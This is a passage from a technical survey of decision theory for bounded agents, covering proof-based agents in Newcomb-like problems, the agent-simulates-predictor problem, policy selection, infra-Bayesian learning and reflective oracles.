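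Proofs of conditional statements can also mislead an agent, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of "if this program cooperates, its opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent if the limit on its proof search is large enough. Given a proof that the program defects, a few more lines would prove the conditional, because its first half would be false, and the program would then defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program defects therefore exists. In the same way, a badly designed agent could take both boxes because it had proved "if A outputs 'one box', the payoff is $0".

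### The limited predictor problem

People who discuss decision theory online call the running example, in which P has a step limit, the limited predictor problem. One of them found that a proof-based agent that searches exhaustively fails for most values of N, however large, even though a large enough N would seem to guarantee success.

Suppose N is random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than its binary digits. Most numbers are like this. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the numbers below 2<sup>n</sup> have a program shorter than n − 10 bits, because there are fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> such programs. The argument has four steps:

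1. P's text specifies N, so it contains at least about log<sub>2</sub> N bits.
2. A proof about P has to quote P's text, so the proof is longer than log<sub>2</sub> N bits.
3. An agent that tries all strings in order of length tries more than N of them before it reaches the proof.
4. By then P has stopped and left the closed box empty.

A larger N doesn't help, because doubling N gives A twice as long to search but also adds a bit to the proof, which doubles the search.

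The second step depends on the proof system. It holds in the system of Duclaux and colleagues if N is written out in the statement, because every proof in that system is at least as long as the statement it proves.

### An agent that keeps track of its own running time

Exhaustive search can succeed if N is very large but has a short definition. One agent in the online discussion works in stages. In stage L, it looks for proofs, at most L characters long, of statements of the form "if A outputs a in fewer than g(L) steps, the payoff is u". Here g(L) is an upper bound, which the designer can work out in advance, on the number of steps the agent has taken by the end of stage L.

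The time condition lets A use the fact that P predicts A correctly if A is quick. Without the condition, A would also have to prove that it finishes in time. That proof might not be short, because A's running time depends on which proofs it finds.

Suppose the proof that P predicts A correctly takes L characters. If N is greater than g(L), A finds the proof in time and takes one box. But g grows extremely fast, because each stage also searches through much longer proofs to guard against misleading conditionals. If these longer proofs have up to 10<sup>L</sup> characters, and there are ten characters to choose from, the search takes roughly 10<sup>10<sup>L</sup></sup> steps, which is doubly exponential in L.

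For L = 1,000, N would have to exceed roughly 10 to the power 10<sup>1,000</sup>. A limit of 10 to the power 10<sup>10,000</sup> is large enough and takes only a few characters to write. But no physical computer could run A for that long, or run P, which has to run A to the end. Exhaustive search can therefore work in principle, but it is of no use to a bounded agent.

### How far does the argument reach?

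The constant one-boxer wins against P with almost any N, random or not, so the argument can't show that winning is impossible. The argument's proponents exclude the constant program because they want one agent that can handle many similar games. If the labels of the two actions were swapped, the constant program would take both boxes and earn $1,000. An agent that searches until a deadline and then outputs "one box" by default wins the original game if its deadline is early enough, but when its search fails in the swapped game, it does no better than the constant program.

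A can avoid searching for a proof by storing the one-boxing proof above as a template with a blank for N. It then reads N from P's text, fills in the blank and checks the result. The finished proof still quotes N, so the second step of the argument holds, but the third fails because A writes the proof directly instead of searching for it. If the finished proof has 100,000 characters and the number of steps needed to check it is the square of its length, A needs about 10<sup>10</sup> steps, which is within a limit of 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>12</sup>.

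A template works only for games of the form it was written for. Critch and colleagues note a similar trade-off between how much two programs may differ and how quickly they can verify each other, and they expect practical programs to guide the search with heuristics. Duclaux and colleagues give some evidence that guided search works. Exhaustive search would have been impractical, but they wrote some of their proofs by hand and produced others with a language-model agent that checked its work in Lean.

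An agent without a template could search for a program that writes the proof, using a method the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The agent tries short programs that take P's text as input, and gives shorter ones more of its time. If an m-bit program writes the proof in t steps, the search takes roughly 2<sup>m</sup> × t steps, plus the time for checking. The program can copy N from its input, so m doesn't depend on N, and t grows only with the number of digits in N. The search therefore finishes in time for every sufficiently large N, even a random one, but if m is 1,000, N has to be well above 10<sup>301</sup>.

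Knowing a lower bound on N doesn't help an agent that still writes the exact N into every proof. But A can instead prove a general statement about every limit of at least M:

"If N is at least M, and A outputs 'one box' within M steps, the payoff is $1,000,000."

This statement doesn't contain the digits of N, so its proof has the same length L for every N. A can confirm that N is at least M by comparing the two numbers, without searching for a proof. If M is greater than g(L), A wins for every N from M upwards.

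| Agent | How it gets a proof | Proof quotes N | Wins for large random N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive searcher | tries all strings | yes | no |
| Exhaustive searcher using a bound M | tries all strings | no | yes, if M is greater than g(L) |
| Template agent | fills in a blank | yes | yes |
| Levin searcher | tries short programs | yes | yes |
| Constant one-boxer | has none | – | yes |

The argument therefore applies only to an agent that tries all strings in order of length and accepts only proofs that quote N. At realistic sizes, such an agent would fail even if N were not random. If N were 2<sup>40</sup>, for example, its definition would be very short, but the fixed part of P's text would still take about 2,000 bits. Any proof that quoted that text would come after about 2<sup>2,000</sup> other strings, but P would stop after about a trillion steps.

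## Can an agent lose by out-computing its predictor?

An agent that searches through every proof loses the million because P stops before the search finishes. An agent can also lose when it has more than enough time, against a predictor much weaker than itself. Gary Drescher described this problem, and Vladimir Slepnev posted it online in 2011 as "agent simulates predictor".

The predictor here doesn't run the agent, which would take too long. It reads the agent's text and reasons about it. The agent has far more computing power, so it can work out the forecast before it chooses, for instance by running P from start to finish. It then follows a rule that looks sensible:

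```
A:  work out whether P fills the box
    if it does, output "both boxes", because $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000
    if it doesn't, output "both boxes", because $1,000 beats $0
```

P can determine that both branches end the same way without running the first line. It leaves the closed box empty, and A collects $1,000. In the running example, P mistakenly leaves the box empty for a late one-boxer, but here P's forecast is correct, and so is A's calculation of it.

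### LaVictoire's two cases

Patrick LaVictoire turned this story into two theorems about proof-based agents. One side reasons in PA and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA is sound, meaning everything PA proves is true, but PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent.

Both theorems rest on a lemma.

**Lemma.** Suppose A outputs either "one box" or "both boxes", and ZFC has a short proof that A finishes within some fixed number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the statement "A outputs 'one box'" is equivalent to "PA proves that A outputs 'one box'".

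If PA proves that A outputs "one box", then A does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if A outputs "one box", a full record of its run can be turned into a PA proof that it does. That proof may be extremely long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

In the first case, which LaVictoire calls "agent trusts predictor", the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search:

```
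P:  search all proofs in PA
    on finding a proof that A outputs "one box", fill the box
    on finding a proof that A outputs "both boxes", leave it empty

A:  for each payoff in turn ($1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0):
        search all ZFC proofs of at most k characters
        on finding a proof that some action leads to this payoff, take that action
    if every search fails, output "both boxes"
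```

If k is large enough, A takes one box and P fills it:

1. Suppose A outputs "one box". By the lemma, PA proves this. PA is sound, so it doesn't also prove that A outputs "both boxes". P therefore fills the box, and the payoff is $1,000,000. ZFC can prove this whole conditional within k characters.
2. A could miss that proof if it first found one that promised too much. Suppose it found a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. A would take both, PA would prove this by writing out A's run, and P would leave the box empty. The payoff would be $1,000. ZFC can check those computations too, so it would contradict itself. The same reasoning rules out proofs that one box pays $1,001,000 or that both boxes pay $1,000,000.
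3. If ZFC is consistent, A therefore reaches the proof in step 1 and outputs "one box". PA proves that it does, and P fills the box.

The second step depends on A searching for the highest payoffs first. A misleading conditional about a high payoff would make A take the action it describes, and the result would show that the conditional was false.

The second case swaps the two proof systems and their limits. P now searches ZFC proofs of at most k characters, and leaves the box empty if it finds nothing. A searches all proofs in PA without any limit. A failed search of that kind never ends, so A needs an oracle that can tell it whether a search would succeed. Despite this help, A takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty:

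1. P's search has a limit, so P always stops. PA can therefore prove what P does by writing out P's run.
2. Suppose P fills the box. PA then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. A looks for that payoff first, so it takes both.
3. Suppose P leaves the box empty. PA then proves that taking both pays $1,000. PA can't prove that either action pays more, because A would take that action and receive less, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A takes both again.
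4. ZFC knows that PA is sound, so it can go through the first three steps in a short proof. P finds this proof that A takes both boxes, and leaves the closed box empty.

### What trust contributes

In the first case, A can prove that P's forecast will match its choice because ZFC proves that PA is sound. In the second, PA can't prove that ZFC is sound, so A can't rule out that P will prove something false. A therefore has no proof that taking one box would lead P to fill it. Some participants in the online discussion concluded that an agent in the second case is right to take both boxes.

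But A can lose even when it trusts P completely. Suppose A reasons in ZFC and can work out everything P does, while P uses PA with a limited search. If P filled the box, A would prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and would take both. P fills the box only when PA proves that A takes one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, P must leave the box empty, and A takes both and gets $1,000. The agent in the first case wins because it can prove that P will be right but can't find out what P will do.

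LaVictoire's follow-up, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, gets the same two results without limiting proof length. The side with the weaker axioms can consult a more powerful oracle, which answers questions about programs that use an ordinary halting oracle. The outcome depends on which side has the stronger axioms and which has more computational power. An agent can lose to a predictor with a weaker oracle, just as it can lose to one with a shorter search.

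### The number game

Slepnev also described a game without boxes in which greater predictive power costs an agent money. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) present it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as a game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

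The human doesn't know how the agent works, only that it predicts well and responds to what it predicts. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent writes 1 and gets $1, even though it is the better predictor. Demanding 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to let the human get the $10.

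The agent predicts perfectly, and its reply is the best one available against a 9. It does badly because the human can count on that reply. If the agent always wrote 5, a human who knew this would write 5 too, and both would get $5.

Firmness is risky here in a way that it isn't in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, because some people may write 9 anyway. Suppose a fraction q of humans adapt to the agent's rule and the rest always write 9. An agent that gives way gets $1 from everyone. An agent that always writes 5 averages $5 × q, which is more than $1 only if more than a fifth of the humans adapt. If both players insist on 9, neither gets anything.

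### Is the problem unfair?

A common reply is that the agent does nothing wrong and the problem penalises intelligence. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects posts on the subject, including one in which Chris Leong asks whether the problem is "fair". In this discussion, a problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent outputs, not on how it arrives at that output. A game would be unfair if it paid agents only when they chose an option because it came first in alphabetical order.

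The problem isn't fair by this definition. Two agents might both take one box, one after simple reasoning and the other only because of the result of a trillion-step calculation. A weak predictor can foresee the first choice and may miss the second, so the agents can earn different amounts for the same output. The same is true of any predictor with limited compute, including P in the running example, so excluding all such problems would exclude every predictor that anyone could build.

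The charge of unfairness also doesn't fit LaVictoire's second case, because P correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes. The charge might apply to a slow one-boxer whose choice the predictor failed to work out.

### Settling the policy early

If a weak predictor can follow only the early part of an agent's thinking, the agent could make its decision there. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a related idea with a blackmail case. A researcher who can read an agent's source code considers blackmailing it with a computer virus. Once the virus is released, the agent can either pay $100 million to stop it or lose at least $150 million. The researcher would lose as much if the virus ran, so they release it only if confident that the agent will pay. They can be confident of this if the agent waits for the threat and then weighs its options, but they never threaten an agent that has already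 chosen a policy of refusing.

A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing the best policy first and then taking the action it assigns to the actual observation. This is the central idea of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Choosing a policy first doesn't solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem by itself, because A makes no observation before choosing. A learns the fact that leads it to take both boxes from its own calculation, so it would have to choose its policy before finishing that calculation.

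Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that does this. It uses a logical inductor, a process whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs. The agent makes its decision in two stages:

1. Run the inductor to an early stage f(n), much smaller than n, and use its probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and outputs an action.
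2. Run the inductor to stage n, and give the results to the chosen policy.

The second stage lets the agent use its full power wherever that helps. Another forum post, *Predictable Exploration*, notes that simply stopping early would make an agent more predictable but less intelligent.

Suppose the predictor can run an inductor to stage g(n), which is less than n, so the agent can work out the forecast by stage n. The agent chooses its policy at stage f(n). If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can reproduce that choice, and the forecast depends on it. At stage f(n) the agent doesn't yet know the forecast and expects a policy of one-boxing to produce a full box, so it chooses that policy and earns $1,000,000.

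The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability of one-boxing, an agent that takes one box with probability p averages

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

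which is highest when p is 1.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows too slowly, the agent's beliefs are still nonsense when it chooses its policy, and if f grows too fast, the agent learns the forecast before choosing. His example is f(n) = log n. In base 2, an agent running the inductor to stage one trillion would choose its policy at about stage 40. His results hold only as n tends to infinity, so they don't establish whether stage 40 is late enough for sensible beliefs.

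A commenter suggested checking for such problems at the very start and deciding as soon as one appears, but Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise them. Another proposed adding an intermediate stage that decides how to use the later ones. Martín Soto answered that more stages better protect the agent from learning too much, but also base more of its decisions on very early, foolish beliefs. He thinks no general solution exists, because "too early" means the agent has taken in too little information and "too late" means too much, so it would already have to know which information it wants to ignore.

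The method is harder to adapt to agents that rely on proofs. Such an agent would have to stop early enough for P to prove what it does, but late enough to have proved that P's forecast will be right. When P has the stronger axioms, there is probably no such stopping point, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. An inductor can learn from experience to trust stronger axioms without proving them sound, so it may come to trust P's forecast while it can still stop early enough for P to predict it.

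### Learning that one-boxing pays

In reply, Kosoy considers a different kind of agent, which meets such predictors repeatedly and learns from the payoffs. This agent can try both options, so it doesn't need a theory of what would happen if it chose differently. It does have to be able to learn a useful regularity about a world it can't fully describe.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is meant to provide this. She explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it is designed to analyse learners when we can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, an infra-Bayesian one can be incomplete. It might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others open.

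Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, represents the simplest incomplete hypotheses as credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis about digits corresponds to the set of all distributions in which every second digit is certain to be 0. The agent judges each policy by its average payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set.

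Kosoy applies this to a predictor that sees the agent's program, memory and random bits at the start of each round and then simulates it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program too expensive for the predictor. When it fails, suppose that the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can then learn this incomplete hypothesis:

"If I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full."

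The hypothesis gives no information about what happens otherwise, so the agent has to assume the worst in those cases.

| Policy | Guaranteed payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Run nothing expensive, take one box | $1,000,000 |
| Run nothing expensive, take both | $1,000 |
| Work out the forecast, then take both | $1,000 |
| Work out the forecast, then take one box | $0 |

The agent chooses the first policy. It may also learn the exact rule by which the predictor turns the agent's state into a forecast, but that rule doesn't specify what the agent's state will be. The rule alone guarantees only $1,000, so it doesn't displace the simpler hypothesis. If no policy can exploit the predictor for more, the agent's behaviour converges to one-boxing. The agent's accurate but partial model of the predictor is sufficient for this.

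*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* extends the method to several repeated problems and gives a sufficient condition for the learner to approximate the best decision. The condition, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls pseudocausality, is roughly that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The closed-box problem meets this condition because the agent faces the same situation in every round.

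Some learners can't settle on one-boxing even after many rounds. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from past rewards and favours the actions with higher estimates. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's probabilities but not its coin tosses, and fills the opaque box for an agent that takes one box 99% of the time. The agent gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of rounds when it takes both boxes. Its estimate for taking both is then higher, so it can't settle on one-boxing. If the predictor foresees every action, including the exploratory ones, taking both always pays $1,000 and the same learner can settle on one-boxing.

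Kosoy's reply also works only if there are future rounds and the agent cares about them. If the agent knows this is its last game, taking one box can't improve any later forecast. A predictor that knows this too will expect the agent to take both. The agent then has no reason to take one box in the round before, and so on back to the first. Kosoy accepts that an agent that cares little about the future may be right to take both when its choice can affect only later forecasts. She points out that an agent that starts in ignorance must value the future to learn anything.

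An agent with spare computing power might practice without playing real games. It could spend the first part of its thinking time on small, randomly chosen problems of the same type, treating each as a single game, and find that agents that decide early earn more. This would help only if it learned this early enough for the real predictor to follow its reasoning.

### The causal answer

Others think that an agent in this position should take both boxes. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for taking one box and for taking both are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them use incorrect principles of rational choice. He addresses this by asking how the predictor makes its prediction, and concludes in favour of a form of causal decision theory.

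Neal's argument for one-boxing doesn't apply to a causal reasoner here, because a weak predictor that only reasons about A's text doesn't run a copy of A.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) reaches a similar result for an agent, Alice, who doesn't fully know her own decision procedure and faces a predictor that may have collected more data about her than she has. If Alice doesn't believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, two-boxing is her only optimal choice by the paper's criterion. An agent that out-computes its predictor is likely to lack that belief.

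A causal reasoner would still prefer to have been a one-boxer. If it could rewrite its own program to one-box before P read it, the rewrite would cause P to fill the box, so causal decision theory would recommend it. But Soares and Fallenstein show that this no longer works once the predictor has a copy of the original program. The causal reasoner then regards the forecast as outside its control and sees no benefit in changing, even if the predictor would have foreseen the change from the original program.

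### Modelling or choosing?

The agent in LaVictoire's second case has an exact description of P and correctly works out P's output. It meets the first two standards of the first section, and can be certain of the output with good reason. Its failure is in choosing, at least if the payoff a program earns is the measure of success. A small change to its program makes this clear:

```
A:  work out whether P fills the box
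    output "one box" whatever the answer
```

This agent does the same calculation and knows just as much about P. P can prove in a few lines that the agent takes one box, so P fills the box and the agent collects $1,000,000. Out-computing the predictor therefore hurts an agent only if the agent uses the result to decide.

Someone could still call the original failure a modelling error, because the losing agent proves "if A outputs 'one box', the payoff is $0". That statement is true, but only because A doesn't output "one box". A can't learn from it what P would have done with a program that took only one box. To choose well, A needs to know that, so it has to reason about what would follow if a fixed program had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions logical counterfactuals. They found no satisfactory theory of them and weren't sure one exists.

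## How can an oracle answer questions about programs that consult it?

Simulating a predictor P or searching for a proof about it takes time. An oracle answers in a single step, so an agent with the right oracle could find out what P does without doing either. But P runs the agent, so a question about P is also a question about a program that consults the oracle.

A halting oracle, the best-known kind, answers whether a given program eventually halts. An agent can use it to find out what any ordinary program outputs, by first checking that the program halts and then running it. But if the agent A consults the oracle, the predictor P must also consult it to run A, and a halting oracle answers only for programs that don't use it.

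No halting oracle can answer questions about every program that consults it, because a program could ask whether it will halt and then do the opposite. A stronger oracle can answer for programs that use the ordinary halting oracle, but not for all programs that use the stronger one, and the same gap reappears at every level. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same pattern in learning. When a class of hypotheses is defined with a given deterministic oracle, that oracle can't compute the probabilities of the best predictor for the class. A stronger oracle can, but it also adds new hypotheses, and it can't compute the best predictor for the enlarged class.

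Weakening the oracle doesn't help either, if its answers remain deterministic. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that correctly reports the output of every program that halts, including programs that consult it, but may give any answer about a program that runs forever. A program can query this oracle about its own output and then output the opposite of the answer. Because that program always halts, the oracle must report its output correctly, but the program makes either answer incorrect.

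### Thresholds and random answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this by asking about probabilities and letting the oracle randomise its answers in borderline cases. Their programs are probabilistic Turing machines that can consult an oracle O. A query asks, roughly, whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, where the threshold p is a fraction from 0 to 1.

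**Definition.** O is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q such that

Pr(T outputs 1 on x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − Pr(T outputs 0 on x),

and O answers queries about T and x as follows:

- If p is less than q, the answer is always 1.
- If p is greater than q, the answer is always 0.
- If p equals q, the answer may be 1 or 0, with any probabilities.

The probabilities in the first line describe T when it runs with O itself. If T always outputs 1 or 0, the two ends of the inequality are equal, so q is the probability that T outputs 1. For a program that tosses two coins and outputs 1 if both land heads, q is 1/4. The oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0 at 0.3, and may answer either way at 0.25. It randomises separately for each query, even when a program repeats one.

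Now consider the program that defeated the deterministic oracle:

```
T:  ask O whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2
    if the answer is 1, output 0
    if the answer is 0, output 1
```

T is like the agent that asked its predictor whether it was more likely than not to take one box and then did the opposite, and again only an even split is consistent. Suppose O answers 1 with probability r, so that q = 1 − r. If r were above 1/2, q would be below the threshold of 1/2 and O would always have to answer 0, which contradicts r being above 1/2. An r below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. At r = 1/2, q equals the threshold, so O is allowed to randomise. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability, and T does the same.

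The probability that O answers 1 depends on the threshold. If T uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.3, so O must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

This reasoning covers one program, but O has to be consistent about infinitely many programs that may query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

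Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed a correct public forecast, requires a continuous function, but the oracle's answers jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Kakutani's theorem instead applies to a rule that assigns a set of permitted values to each point, and guarantees that some point is among its own permitted values. Each set must be non-empty and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The rule must also have a closed graph, so that a limit of permitted values is also permitted.

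For T, the rule takes r to 1 if r is less than 1/2 and to 0 if r is more than 1/2. At 1/2 it permits every number from 0 to 1, including 1/2 itself, so r = 1/2 is a fixed point. If the rule permitted only 0 and 1 there, T would have no fixed point, so the proof depends on the oracle being able to randomise.

The general proof uses two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second gives each program, at each stage of its run, a number meant to be its probability of eventually outputting 1. A pair of lists determines which new pairs are permitted:

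1. In the new first list, the entry for a query is 1 if the program's number in the old second list is above the threshold, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any entry is permitted.
2. In the new second list, a program that has halted gets its output, 1 or 0. A program about to take an ordinary step gets the old number for its next state. A program about to toss a coin or consult the oracle gets the average of the old numbers for its two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For an oracle call, the weights come from the old first list.

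The permitted sets meet the conditions of the theorem as Ky Fan extended it to infinite lists in 1952. Some pair of lists is therefore among its own permitted updates. In that pair, the second list agrees with what programs do when they use the first list as their oracle, and the first list gives correct answers about the second, so the first list is a reflective oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a construction that finds the oracle's answers for a finite set of queries whose programs ask only about one another. They turn n queries, whose programs each consult the oracle at most B times, into a game with n(2B + 1) players. One player for each query chooses 1 or 0, and the oracle answers that query with the same probabilities the player uses in a Nash equilibrium. The other players supply independent copies of each random answer. For T, with one query and one call, the game has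 three players.

### Recovering the probability

The oracle answers only 1 or 0, but an agent can find q by binary search. It first queries the oracle with a threshold of 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that can contain q, so with 20 queries the agent can find q to within about one part in a million.

A random answer doesn't stop the search from closing in on q. If q is exactly 1/2, the first answer may send the search into either half, but 1/2 is an endpoint of both, and every later answer moves the search back towards it. The search can't establish that q is exactly 1/2 rather than a number extremely close to it. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this limit is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument.

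Binary search also lets a program imitate T without running it. The program tosses a fair coin before each query. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. If q is 0.101 in binary, or 5/8, the first three answers are 1, 0 and 1, although the third is random because its threshold equals q. The program stops at the first query with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and at the third with probability 1/8, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. It needs only two queries on average, however long T runs.

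### Programs that never halt

If a program sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 add up to less than 1. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The definition allows q to be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. An agent that recovers q gets probabilities that add up to 1, q for output 1 and 1 − q for output 0, because the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. If T never halts, q can be any number from 0 to 1.

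jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, recounts that an earlier version of the oracle answered 0 about any program that didn't halt with every possible oracle. Filling in the missing probability made it much simpler to define universal learners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* regards this as a conceptual departure from Solomonoff's theory. It develops an alternative in which programs that never halt contribute nothing, although the agents built that way can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

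Because the oracle fills in these gaps, it can't be used to decide whether programs halt. For example, a program might run another program h and output 1 if h halts. If h halts, q is 1. If h runs forever, q could be anything, including 1, so the oracle may give the same answers in both cases. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no program can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle.

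### Newcomb's problem with a shared oracle

Suppose that A and P can both consult O. P still runs A for at most N steps, and calls O whenever A does. A obtains P's text by the recursion theorem and follows this rule:

```
A:  ask O whether P fills the box with probability greater than 1/2
    if the answer is 1, output "one box"
    otherwise, output "both boxes"
```

A makes a single query, so it finishes in time for any reasonable N. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. A takes one box with probability r, and the copy of A inside P does the same, so P fills the box with probability r. The definition then requires r to be 1 if it is more than 1/2 and 0 if it is less, so r can be 0, 1/2 or 1.

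There are therefore three consistent outcomes. In the first, the box is always full and A always takes it alone. In the second, the box is always empty and A always takes both. In the third, the real A and its copy get independent random answers from the oracle, so P is right only half the time. Which outcome occurs depends on which reflective oracle A and P consult, since their code doesn't determine it. Löb's theorem gave a definite answer for the corresponding pair of programs that search for proofs, because a proof of the good outcome had to exist.

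The oracle's freedom depends on the agent's rule. An agent that takes both boxes when the answer is 1, and one box when it is 0, is the program T in another form and leaves only r = 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to write a causal decision theorist with a single query. Scale the payoffs so that the largest, $1,001,000, counts as 1. Write a program E that puts each action in turn in place of the agent's choice, works out the payoff, and outputs 1 with probability

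1/2 + 1/2 × (payoff of both boxes − payoff of one box).

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes both boxes if the answer is 1. P's forecast doesn't depend on the substituted action, so taking both boxes raises the average payoff by $1,000. E therefore outputs 1 with probability about 50.05%, so the oracle has to answer 1 and the agent takes both boxes.

| Agent | Probability that the box is full | Average payoff |
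|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | 0, 1/2 or 1 | $1,000, $500,500 or $1,000,000 |
| Does the opposite | 1/2 | $500,500 |
| Causal decision theorist | 0 | $1,000 |
| Always takes one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Each of these agents could use binary search to find the probability that its box is full, to any precision. By the four standards of the first section, the agent then has an exact description of P and good probabilities for P's output. But the oracle doesn't make the agent choose well. The causal decision theorist, like the self-reading program, correctly expects an empty box and takes both boxes.

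When several causal decision theorists of this kind play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. When a game has several equilibria, the outcome therefore depends on the oracle, as it does for the agent that copies the answer.

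### Approximating the oracle

The existence proof gives no method for finding the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues supplied one by proving that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

The algorithm lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k, it has a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2<sup>−k</sup>. It tests the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table to answer their calls to the oracle. If a program already outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, the table must give its query the answer 1, and the same applies to outputs of 0. If the table passes, the algorithm looks for a table at stage k + 1 that refines it and also passes. If there is none, it backtracks and tries another table.

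A reflective oracle exists, and rounding it gives a table that passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the algorithm backtracks to it only finitely often. Every entry eventually stops changing, and the final answers form a reflective oracle.

However, no stage has an error bound. An agent that stops at stage 50 may conclude that the box is full, even though at a later stage it would have discarded that table and concluded that the box is empty. The number of possible tables also grows quickly, reaching 1,025<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, at stage 10.

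No algorithm can provide the missing error bound. Suppose a program could compute O's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Then a deterministic program T′ could estimate the probability that O answers 1 when asked whether T′ outputs 1 more than half the time. T′ would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since T′ has only one possible output, a reflective O would have to answer 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the estimate is accurate enough to tell which. T′ would therefore always output the opposite of O's answer, so O could not be reflective.

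Some reflective oracles aren't limit-computable. The value of q for a program that never halts is arbitrary, so the oracle's answers about such programs can encode any probabilities, including ones that no algorithm can approximate.

### Oracles with a time limit

A bounded agent needs a computable oracle. The forum post *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why it isn't enough to require correct answers only about programs that finish within some time limit, such as a fixed polynomial in the size of the input. A program could take a number n and run some long computation for n steps. If the computation hasn't finished, the program asks the oracle about itself with 2<sup>n</sup> in place of n. Writing down 2<sup>n</sup> takes only about n steps, so every program in the chain stays within its own limit. But a chain that starts at 10 steps continues with 1,024 and then with about 10<sup>308</sup>.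 The oracle would therefore have to answer correctly about every program that halts, however long it runs.

The post's remedy is to let a program ask only about programs whose limit is no larger than its own. This leaves finitely many queries to make consistent, so a computer can find suitable answers by brute force. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses such an oracle to build a relative of the logical inductor. Its statement of the rule lets the oracle give any answer about a program that exceeds the limit or asks about a program with a larger one.

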